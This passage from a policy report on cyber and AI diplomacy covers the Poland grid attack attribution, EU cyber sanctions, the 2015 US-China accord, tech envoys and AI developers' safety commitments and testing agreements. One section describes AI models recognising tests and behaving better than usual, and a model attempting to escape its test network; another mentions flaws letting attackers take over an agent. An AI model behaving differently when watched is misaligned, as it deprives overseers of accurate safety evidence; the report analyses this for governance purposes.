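Governments outside this channel need contacts of their own. The Australian case involved close allies, and a country without such ties to Washington or Beijing could wait even longer to learn whose model had entered its systems. Its foreign ministry can start by making sure that its technical contact in the UN directory knows how to reach the national AI safety institute, if there is one. It can then ask the few governments with leading AI developers to name an office that will answer questions about a model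 at any hour.

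## Responding to broken rules and measuring whether rules work

Warning channels help when neither government meant harm. If a government breaks a rule on purpose, the victim has to find out who did it, decide whether to name the culprit in public, persuade allies to join in and choose a penalty. Engineers, ministers, diplomats and lawyers each handle part of this, and a case can stall with any of them.

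### Naming the culprit behind the attack on Poland's power grid

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit 30 wind and solar installations and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency response team. The attack failed, but according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, it could have cut power to 500,000 people in midwinter.

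Investigators first had to work out which hackers had attacked Poland's grid. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, blamed Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CERT Polska disagreed because its analysts found that another group, Dragonfly, had previously used the same internet addresses. The FBI had tied Dragonfly to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The match was still puzzling, because Dragonfly had targeted energy companies before without trying to destroy anything. If Poland had accused the GRU in January and then corrected itself, Russia could have cited the correction for years.

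CERT Polska went no further because it may only describe how attackers worked and point to a likely group, SecurityWeek reported. Accusing a state is a decision for ministers. In its 2018 statement on NotPetya, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), Britain treated these as separate steps. The technical agency assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible", and the government then "made the judgement" that the Kremlin was responsible. Ministers can consider motive and the wider political situation, which server logs don't record.

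The joint accusation came on 13 July 2026, six and a half months after the attack. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement, blamed Centre 16 for sabotage in Poland and listed eight other member states as targets. Britain also blamed Centre 16 for the attack on the Polish grid. France published a technical report on the centre's units and suppliers, which gave doubtful governments details they could check. The United States issued an advisory, co-signed by agencies from a dozen allied countries, that helped network managers protect themselves by describing how Centre 16 looks for devices with weak passwords.

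The coalition was much wider than the one for NotPetya, an attack that seven states publicly blamed on Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*. It was not much faster, since Britain and the United States issued their statements on NotPetya about seven and a half months after the attack. The Australian Government (2018) said it reached its own view on NotPetya through advice from its intelligence agencies and consultation with the American and British governments. A country with weaker intelligence agencies would have to rely mostly on such consultation.

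Russia's mission to the EU replied that Moscow was ready to investigate incidents professionally, but that the EU preferred to accuse it in public, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The offer is hard to take seriously when the suspect is Russia's own security service. But a distant government with no evidence of its own may find the offer reasonable, so accusers have good reason to publish as much evidence as possible.

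The penalties only partly matched the accusation. The EU imposed asset freezes and travel bans on nine people and four entities, and Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that Centre 16 was not on the EU's new list. The intelligence officers the EU mentioned were from the GRU, and the others were criminals, self-proclaimed hacktivists and companies.

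Criminal charges are the other common penalty. They put detailed evidence on record, but a trial usually requires the suspect to travel to a country that will arrest them. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* noted that two years later none had appeared in an American court.

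In August 2026 CERT Polska revealed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. They had used a private mobile data network, a route CERT Polska's analysts had not seen before. The investigation took more than three months. Governments had accused Russia before the public knew the full extent of the attack, which was reasonable because they only needed to be sure who was responsible.

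### The EU's toolbox and its sanctions

EU governments agreed in 2017 on a "cyber diplomacy toolbox", a set of joint responses to hostile cyber operations that ranges from dialogue and help for the victim to formal protests, coordinated attribution and sanctions. It is meant to let a small member state respond with the backing of all 27 members.

Sanctions needed a separate legal basis, and the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, adopted one in May 2019. A decision under the common foreign and security policy sets out who may be put on the sanctions list, and a regulation makes the freeze on their assets binding on banks and businesses. The rules also cover attempted attacks and people who finance or equip the attackers. According to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*, the Council can respond to attacks on countries outside the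 EU if this serves its foreign policy. The current listings run until May 2027 and the legal framework until May 2028.

These foreign policy decisions need unanimity, so one government can stop a listing by voting against it. People on the list can challenge their listing in the EU's courts, so the Council needs reasons it is willing to defend there. Listing a person is also legally separate from holding a state responsible, which each member state decides for itself. This makes it easier to list a hacker when governments disagree about blaming the hacker's country. It also means the accusation and the penalty can fall on different people, as they did in July.

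Most of the figures below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and those for the latest round come from its *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

| Date | People | Entities | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | Several attacks, including NotPetya |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2015 attack on the German parliament |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Attacks on critical infrastructure and state systems |
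| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2020 attacks on Estonia |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Activities of two Chinese companies and one Iranian company |
| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | Attacks and support for attacks from Russia |
| November 2026 | 0 | 1 | Attacks on Ukrainian, American and EU bodies and companies |
| Total | 27 | 12 | |

The total is correct only if the Council has removed nobody from the list. The EU announced sanctions on nine people in July, but *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, lists eight under the cyber rules. The ninth probably falls under the separate sanctions for Russian efforts to destabilise Europe.

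The listings have been slow. Five years passed between the attack on the German parliament and the sanctions for it, and more than four in the Estonian case. The Council added nobody between October 2020 and June 2024, which included more than two years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze, who studied five cases for the German research institute SWP in 2021, found that attribution was slow and relied on intelligence from partners in NATO, and that the legal criteria did not always fit the technical facts.

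There is no evidence that the sanctions reduce attacks. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) claims that the July package significantly raises the costs of Russia's behaviour, but does not estimate them. A GRU officer without a European bank account loses little beyond the ability to travel to the EU. Companies are more exposed. In March the EU sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese firm whose products attackers allegedly used to compromise more than 65,000 devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities*. Sanctions have a better chance of changing what a firm like that does, because it may need foreign customers, suppliers and banks.

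### The 2015 accord between the United States and China

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi made the most closely measured promise about state hacking. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual ..." for commercial advantage. According to Barrinha and Renard's *Cyber-diplomacy*, the two sides also agreed to help with each other's cybercrime investigations, and they set up a hotline and a mechanism to monitor the accord. The accord did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

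FireEye, an American security company, had records from well before the promise. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. The report counts 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

| Month | Active break-ins |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
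| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word. FireEye was more cautious and treated the accord as one event in a longer change. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, and nearly half of the total drop had happened by July 2015.

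However, the early start does not explain the other half of the drop. Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active break-ins a month from the autumn of 2015, so the count fell by at least three-quarters in the few months around the summit. FireEye suggested that China may have held its hackers back to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. That would explain a pause, but the count stayed low through the following spring.

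The decline has several possible causes:

- **Charges.** The fall began just after American prosecutors charged the five officers in May 2014. Some Obama administration officials took it as proof of their approach, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.
- **The threat of sanctions.** In the weeks before the summit, newspapers reported that the White House was preparing economic sanctions on Chinese companies.
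- **Xi's reforms.** Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, which would have reduced freelance theft whatever Washington did.
- **More careful hacking.** FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. Some groups may also have become harder to detect.

The charges and the reforms could explain the start of the decline, and the threat of sanctions could explain the steep drop in 2015. The accord probably mattered mostly because it let Xi avoid those sanctions without appearing to give in. But the threat and the accord came within weeks of each other, so monthly counts cannot separate their effects.

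The data were also incomplete, because FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. Victims often discover a break-in months later, so the count for May 2016, which FireEye published in June, was almost certainly too low. A more basic problem is that the accord forbade only theft for a commercial purpose, and investigators can rarely tell what the purpose was. In one case, a group copied files on navigation software from an American technology company. The files could have helped a Chinese manufacturer or a Chinese missile designer, and only theft for the manufacturer would have broken the accord.

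FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and the Justice Department accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. Large intrusions have continued since. In July 2025, according to the RUSI collection, Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked hackers were among those exploiting a flaw in its SharePoint software that exposed hundreds of organisations. Much of this later activity looks like political or military spying, which the accord allowed. Chinese hacking clearly returned, but it is unclear whether commercial theft ever went back to its early 2014 level.

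### Why incident counts are not enough

Researchers have two other main sources of evidence on compliance. Datasets such as the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker list publicly known operations with their victims and suspected sponsors. UNIDIR also hosts a survey in which governments can record how they carry out the UN's recommendations. States did not adopt the draft checklist on norms in 2025, but it remains on the Global Mechanism's agenda and could make survey answers easier to compare. However, governments complete the survey themselves and choose whether to publish the results. They will readily report a new policy on software flaws but are unlikely to report that their intelligence services have placed malware in a neighbour's power grid.

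Incident counts can move in the opposite direction from the conduct they are meant to measure. Suppose states carry out 100 serious intrusions in one year and victims discover 20 per cent of them. The next year states carry out 60, but better tools let victims discover 40 per cent. The published total rises from 20 to 24, although the real number has fallen by two-fifths. If hackers improve faster than defenders, the published total can fall while intrusions rise, which makes a failing norm look successful.

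Many incidents also break no norm, because the UN's 11 norms don't prohibit spying as such. A useful count would include only conduct that a norm covers, such as damage to critical infrastructure, and would weight it by severity. It would also need a comparison, perhaps with similar targets that the norm doesn't protect or with the years before states agreed to it. We can learn from the 2015 accord only because FireEye's records began two and a half years before it. If they had begun in September 2015, they could have shown a low count, but not that the decline started before the accord.

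### Whether a broken norm still matters

Supporters of norms argue that a rule can shape expectations even when states break it. After the July statements, NATO's governing council called on Russia to stop activities that "disregard agreed international norms", according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex*.

How an accused state responds is also evidence of whether a rule works. Russia denied attacking Polish power plants rather than claiming a right to do so, and Putin called European accusations of sabotage baseless. The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule.

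Sceptics answer that a government will deny sabotage whether or not a norm exists, because admitting it would invite retaliation. Repeated violations may also lead people to expect more of them, regardless of the UN text. If every winter brings another attack on a power grid and another statement, engineers and generals will plan for more attacks.

The sceptics have the stronger point about deterrence, though the wider list of accusers in 2026 suggests that the norms help governments assemble a coalition. Accused governments' responses are the next thing to watch. If they move from "we didn't do it" to "everyone does this", the expectation that governments follow the norms is weakening, even if the number of attacks stays the same. China moved in that direction at the UN in 2025, when it asked whether the United States had ever placed malicious software in others' infrastructure.

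### What would count as breaking a promise on AI

Rules on advanced AI should define a violation as a failure to take agreed precautions or to report an accident. If an accident with an AI model were in itself a violation, governments would have a strong reason to hide it.

| Promise | Violation | Who might notice first | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before a large training run continues | The developer skips the test or ignores its result | Employees, auditors | Training and test records |
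| Report a serious loss of control | The developer or its government conceals the event | The victim, employees | Logs from both sides |
| Keep training below an agreed amount of compute | A larger or undeclared training run | Intelligence agencies, chip suppliers | Proof of what the chips were doing |
| Keep people involved in major military decisions | A system acts without the promised human decision | Officers inside the armed forces | Military records, which states keep secret |

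Concealment is the violation most like a cyber intrusion, because a victim outside the developer's country may have its own logs. The military promise would be the hardest for outsiders to verify, because the physical damage would look the same whether an officer approved each target or a machine chose its own.

A limit on compute falls in between, because outsiders can find a large data centre but can't see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the fingerprints match the record. The method might reveal an undeclared run without letting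 inspectors take away a copy of the model. But it depends on a good list of who owns the chips and on governments giving inspectors access to them, which no rival governments have agreed to do.

### Why testing a model is harder than tracing an intrusion

Investigators who trace an intrusion are studying a past event. The intruder may have deleted files or planted false clues, but the investigation can't change what happened. CERT Polska could correct the two companies because everyone was looking for the origin of the same attack.

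Testers use safety tests to predict what a model will do in situations that have not arisen yet. Suppose they run 1,000 trials and the model never attempts to escape its test network. They can be about 95 per cent confident that it would attempt to escape in fewer than 3 in 1,000 such trials. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, that result is still compatible with almost 3,000 attempts a day. More trials without an attempt would lower this figure, but only if they resemble real use.

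Tests may not show how an AI model behaves in real use, because models can often detect that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The same month, Anthropic's safety assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 described an attempt by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, to examine an early version. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

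A model might recognise a test from small details, such as invented company names or a chance to break the rules that appears too conveniently. If it then behaves better than usual, the results will overstate how well it usually behaves. Testers can respond by making the scenarios more realistic, or by looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test and suppressing them. The second method needs access to the model's internal workings, which a developer is unlikely to give a foreign government.

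Inspectors would also have to know that they had tested the right model. A developer could submit a cautious version and sell or use another, or change the model after it passed. A digital fingerprint of the tested files would reveal a substitution only if inspectors could also check the files the developer runs.

An agreement on AI therefore shouldn't treat a passed test as proof of compliance, or a failed one as proof of bad faith. Governments can more easily verify that a developer ran the agreed tests on the declared model, kept the records and acted on a bad result. Companies' track record on their own safety promises is a reason to have outsiders check these things.

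### Four indicators for a ministry

A ministry needs measures that can show when its work is failing. Counting meetings, signatures or joint statements won't do that, because these can all increase without anyone changing their behavior.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of warning | Hours from a developer's discovery of an accident to a reply from the foreign duty office, in drills and real cases | Staff prepare for drills announced in advance |
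| Source of first news | Share of serious foreign AI accidents affecting the country that the ministry first hears about through an official channel | Accidents that nobody discovers |
| Repeatable tests | Share of exchanged test results that a partner's AI safety institute can reproduce on the same model version | Both institutes use a test that the model recognises |
| Legal coverage | Share of leading developers with a legal duty to report a serious loss of control to their government | Laws that nobody enforces |

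Where the ministry first hears of a case is probably the best single measure, because it is hard to improve without better cooperation. But there will be only a handful of cases a year, so the ministry should write a short account of each one alongside the percentage. Speed of warning is easier to measure often, and unannounced drills at night would make the results more realistic.

The ministry should start collecting these figures before it signs anything, when a poor result would embarrass nobody. Someone outside the negotiating team should keep them, because diplomats who spent two years on an agreement will want it to look successful. If the ministry still learns about most accidents from newspapers two years after an agreement takes effect, it should stop drafting further commitments and find out where the warnings are being held up.

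## Working with technology companies and AI developers

An AI developer's employees are usually the first to learn of an accident with its model, and for most foreign ministries that developer is abroad. A ministry that wants early warnings therefore needs contacts in companies as well as governments. Denmark set out to build such contacts in 2017, when it became the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry.

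### Denmark's technology ambassador

Denmark's foreign minister announced the ambassadorship in HuffPost's *TechPlomacy*, arguing that the country needed close relations with companies such as Google, Apple and Alibaba, just as it did with other states. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, was a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo and Afghanistan.

The ambassador's mandate covered the whole world. In 2022 the Tony Blair Institute counted eight staff in Silicon Valley, seven in Copenhagen and one in Beijing. The post had six goals, including representing Denmark to technology companies, advising the government at home, building coalitions abroad and promoting Danish exports and investment. These goals can conflict, because an ambassador who hopes a company will build a data centre in Denmark has a reason not to press it on privacy.

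Klynge struggled at first to get serious meetings. Eight months into the job, he told the Mountain View Voice that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to" (*Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, 2018). One exception was Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who was willing to talk. Klynge had begun with friendly public statements and became more critical when they did not work.

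When VentureBeat asked Klynge what had changed in Silicon Valley since he arrived, his first answer was "not enough" (*Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy*, 2019). He did think that by October 2019 executives had become less hostile to the idea of regulation, mainly because of scandals over election meddling and leaks of personal data.

His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, found it easier to meet senior executives. The office's persistence may have helped, but the EU was also writing new rules for online platforms by then, which gave companies a reason to get to know European officials.

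It is harder to show that the ambassador changed what companies do. In *Democracy*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists its own results on democracy for 2021 to 2023, including policy proposals for the EU, a dialogue with ten European technology companies and help in putting responsible technology on the agenda of the UN Human Rights Council. This is useful diplomatic work, but none of it is a change in a company's product or conduct.

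Part of the explanation is legal. Jovan Kurbalija, director of the training organisation DiploFoundation, told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark could not negotiate AI rules with technology companies because that was the EU's job. Klynge had also concluded that a small country would never win a fight with the largest companies on its own, so he judged his work by how many other governments and companies he could bring into the discussion. By that measure the post has done well. Denmark and Australia now lead a network of cyber and technology ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its annual retreat, according to the Danish foreign ministry's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*.

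The ministry later moved the ambassador from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen. *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, explains that the team in California could handle daily contacts while the ambassador spent more time with EU partners and other regions. The ministry now lists offices only in Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. A ministry working on AI would be worse off without a post in Beijing, because several leading developers are Chinese.

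### The first ambassador's move to Microsoft

In January 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would become its head of government affairs in Europe from 1 March, reporting to Brad Smith, whom he had praised two years earlier. Klynge described the move in a post called *New crew, (almost) same mission*. Denmark named his successor in August 2020. Klynge later joined the Danish Chamber of Commerce.

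There is no public evidence that Klynge favoured Microsoft while he was ambassador. But an envoy's move to a technology company can harm a government even without misconduct. The envoy knows which arguments officials find hard to answer and how far they are prepared to go in a negotiation. Other companies may also hesitate to confide in the next envoy if they think that person could soon work for a competitor.

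A ministry can reduce the problem with a paid waiting period of about a year and a rule that envoys must report job talks as soon as they begin. It can't simply avoid people with ties to industry. The Tony Blair Institute found that four of the five technology ambassadors who worked mainly with companies had been business executives. The temptation of a company job will be stronger in AI, where a senior role may come with shares worth far more than a diplomat's lifetime salary.

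### The countries that followed

By early 2023, about 20 of the more than 70 consulates in the San Francisco Bay Area had a technology envoy or ambassador, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). France appointed an ambassador with a global mandate similar to Denmark's. Britain, Canada and Switzerland gave the technology role to their consuls general in San Francisco, who already had staff and an office there. Austria's envoy shared an office with the country's trade and investment agencies. In September 2022, the EU opened an office in San Francisco, which the Irish consulate hosts.

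*Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area* (Ittelson and Rauchbauer, 2023) is based on interviews with 37 technology diplomats and company staff. Rauchbauer had some stake in the subject as Austria's former envoy, but the interviews include plenty of criticism. Companies liked having one person to call in the Danish government. They complained that other governments were hard to navigate and that some envoys had so little say at home that talking to them achieved nothing. They also thought some envoys came to promote a finished policy when they could have helped to shape it. Some companies saw governments mainly as customers and were reluctant to discuss wider policy.

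The diplomats also complained that company structures were hard to understand and changed without notice. Envoys sometimes had to ask the US government or their own embassy in Washington for help finding the right person at a company a few miles from their own offices.

European countries had most of the government outposts in the Bay Area (43). Asia-Pacific countries had 14, and poorer countries had very few. A country that can't afford an office in San Francisco could share one with its neighbours, much as EU members can use the EU's. It could also appoint an envoy at its Washington embassy who travels to California several times a year. An envoy's title and location probably matter less than being able to get an answer from the capital within a day.

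### What companies promised on cyber security

Companies have also proposed rules for governments. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" at a security conference in San Francisco. Under it, governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the companies that could fix them instead of keeping them for later use. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was behind them.

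Microsoft stood to benefit from the proposed convention, since its products are a common target. But Smith also had a good argument for it, which grew stronger three months later when the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret. Even so, no government opened negotiations on the convention. In 2019 Microsoft helped fund the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which records attacks and helps victims but has no authority over states.

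| Initiative | Who joined | Main promise | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Geneva Convention, 2017 | No state | States would spare civilians and companies from cyberattacks in peacetime | No negotiations |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018 | 34 companies at first, later more than 150 | Protect all customers; help no government attack "innocent citizens and enterprises" | Members' policies on reporting software flaws; joint principles against hackers for hire |
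| Paris Call, 2018 | More than 1,200 supporters, including about 80 states | Nine principles, including protection of elections and a ban on private retaliation | Working groups and reports; no checks on compliance |

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord set out what technology companies would do for their part. Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco were among the first to sign, but Apple, Amazon and Google were not. Members have done most to keep the promises that also help their business, such as making it easier for researchers to report security flaws. The promise not to help governments carry out cyberattacks on innocent targets is harder to check, because no outsider audits it and a company that works for an intelligence agency can always say that the target wasn't innocent.

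France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace with states, companies and civil society groups. The United States joined in 2021, while Russia and China stayed out. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* credits the Paris Call with helping the UN's work by clarifying some of its concepts and norms. This is useful, but the Call requires very little of its supporters, and a government can sign it without changing anything its intelligence agencies do.

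These initiatives also helped companies win a regular place in diplomacy. Microsoft announced an office for UN relations on the same day it hired Klynge. A company with permanent staff in New York can follow the UN's cyber talks more closely than many small states.

### Who gets a seat at the UN cyber talks

Companies, researchers and civil society groups have two main ways to attend the Global Mechanism's formal meetings. Non-profit groups that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council can tell the secretariat that they wish to attend. Everyone else, including nearly all companies, has to apply, and the chair sends the list of applicants to every state. Those who attend can speak at a set time and submit papers, but they don't negotiate the text.

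A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. In the first round, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants (54 per cent), according to EU Cyber Direct. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) gives a different count, 43 of 70 (61 per cent). The two counts may cover different groups of applicants. The blocked applicants included the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had organised side events and training for diplomats.

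This was not new. In 2022 Russia blocked 27 applicants to the second Open-Ended Working Group, and Ukraine blocked five from Russia.

The rule has a reasonable defence. States agreed to it by consensus, and some might have refused a permanent forum without it. Governments have to carry out whatever the talks decide, whereas a company or campaign group answers only to its owners or funders. Some states also fear that outside groups will strengthen the Western side. They have some grounds for this, since EU Cyber Direct itself expects most of the outside expertise to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America unless others get help to take part.

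The main argument against the rule is that many blocked applicants run the networks or respond to the attacks that the diplomats are discussing. An applicant that doesn't know why a state objected can't answer the objection or correct a mistake. In the agreement that created the Mechanism, states promised to use objections "judiciously", which is hard to reconcile with blocking more than half the applicants. The chair spoke to the objecting states, but none changed its mind.

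Giving each state a right to object to applicants is defensible, but states should have to explain their objections. States could require a written reason, or require several states to object before an applicant is excluded. Either change would need consensus, so the states that object most often could block it. Stakeholders can still organise side events, join a friendly government's delegation or brief the thematic groups as experts. States disagree about these briefings. Some think the groups can hear from anyone because they are informal, while others want the plenary's rules to apply everywhere.

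A similar rule would do more damage in talks on AI. If a model broke into another country's systems, one state could stop the developer from explaining to the forum what had happened. The founding text of an AI forum should therefore let the chair invite any company whose model was involved in an incident, even if some states object.

### The Seoul commitments and how companies kept them

The best-known joint promise by AI developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Most signatories were American, but they included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. In the plan, the company would define the level at which it considered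 those risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is a much stronger promise than anything in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, because keeping it could mean giving up a valuable product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published plans, or 60 per cent of the signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A plan combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. The criteria are strict, and a low score doesn't prove that a company's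 models are unsafe, but it does mean that an outsider couldn't use the plan to tell when the company would stop.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen copy. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. But a foreign government can't see undisclosed precautions either, so it can't rely on them.

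Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can avoid a promise by disputing what it covers. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its safety information only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the first release experimental, maintained that it was keeping its public promises. If a pledge applies to a "release", its wording needs to make clear whether that includes an experimental version that anyone can use.

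Companies can also withdraw their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision, among others, in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The decision is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But if a company will keep a promise only until competition makes that difficult, governments shouldn't rely on it.

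### Testing agreements with developers

A government learns more about a model by testing it than by reading the developer's plan. In August 2024 the American AI safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The British institute has similar arrangements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and a version of Anthropic's Claude before the companies released them.

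Developers can share more with governments than the product that customers see. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the company gave British testers early versions of its safeguards and a model with some of its protections removed. CAISI, the American testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

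This is the best evidence that voluntary cooperation can make a product safer. But the developer wanted the flaws fixed as much as the government did. An agreement comes under more strain when testers find a weakness that would delay a release or embarrass the developer.

Under these agreements a developer can refuse access, offer it late or release the model before the testers have finished. The institutes can't block a release. According to *Time* magazine, Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. Testers can still find problems after a release, but the government can't prepare for them beforehand.

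Testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while the three said they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement. Either way, employees at other companies may now be more guarded with outside testers. An agreement should specify which staff may speak to testers and what they may discuss without asking permission.

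A ministry can help its AI safety institute to get better terms, especially from a foreign developer. The most useful ones are:

- **Time.** Testers get a fixed number of weeks with the model before release, and the clock restarts if the developer changes it substantially.
- **Depth.** They can test the model with its safeguards on and off, and see its reasoning where the model produces any.
- **Refusals.** The institute may say publicly that a developer declined or delayed a test, even if it may not publish the results.
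- **Foreign partners.** The developer agrees beforehand which findings the institute can pass to other governments, and how quickly.

The clause on refusals does not burden a developer that cooperates, and it gives a voluntary agreement some force. Developers will probably resist the last clause most, because each additional government that receives a secret could leak it. But without that clause, an institute that discovers a danger to another country may have to ask the developer's permission before warning anyone there.

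### The developers' proposals for limits and delays

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading developers separately proposed ways to control the pace of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

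OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Anthropic's training delay has already begun and needs nobody else's agreement, but one company can't slow the field much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue in the meantime. The delay may matter more as a sign that a leading developer can wait six weeks without collapsing. Governments can cite it to companies that call any pause impossible.

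OpenAI's proposal could have a larger effect if the other developers joined, but they would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and OpenAI has published its own figures. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

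Kaplan's objection is strong, and it applies to any single number, including the compute thresholds that governments already use. Several measures together would be harder to game, particularly if AI safety institutes chose some of the tests and kept them secret until the day of testing.

The companies can't settle this alone, even if they agree. Competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so governments might have to approve a joint limit. Developers that didn't help draft the limits, including the Chinese ones, would need a reason to accept them. Someone other than the companies would also have to check the figures.

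The proposals still give diplomats a useful public record of what two leading developers say they could accept. A ministry should ask each company whether it would support the same limit as a legal duty, who it would allow to inspect its results, and what it would do if a rival exceeded the limit. A company that backs a limit in public but lobbies against it in parliament would need to explain the inconsistency.

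### When a developer and its own government disagree

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a foreign government can't rely on a developer's word alone. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions on use and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems.

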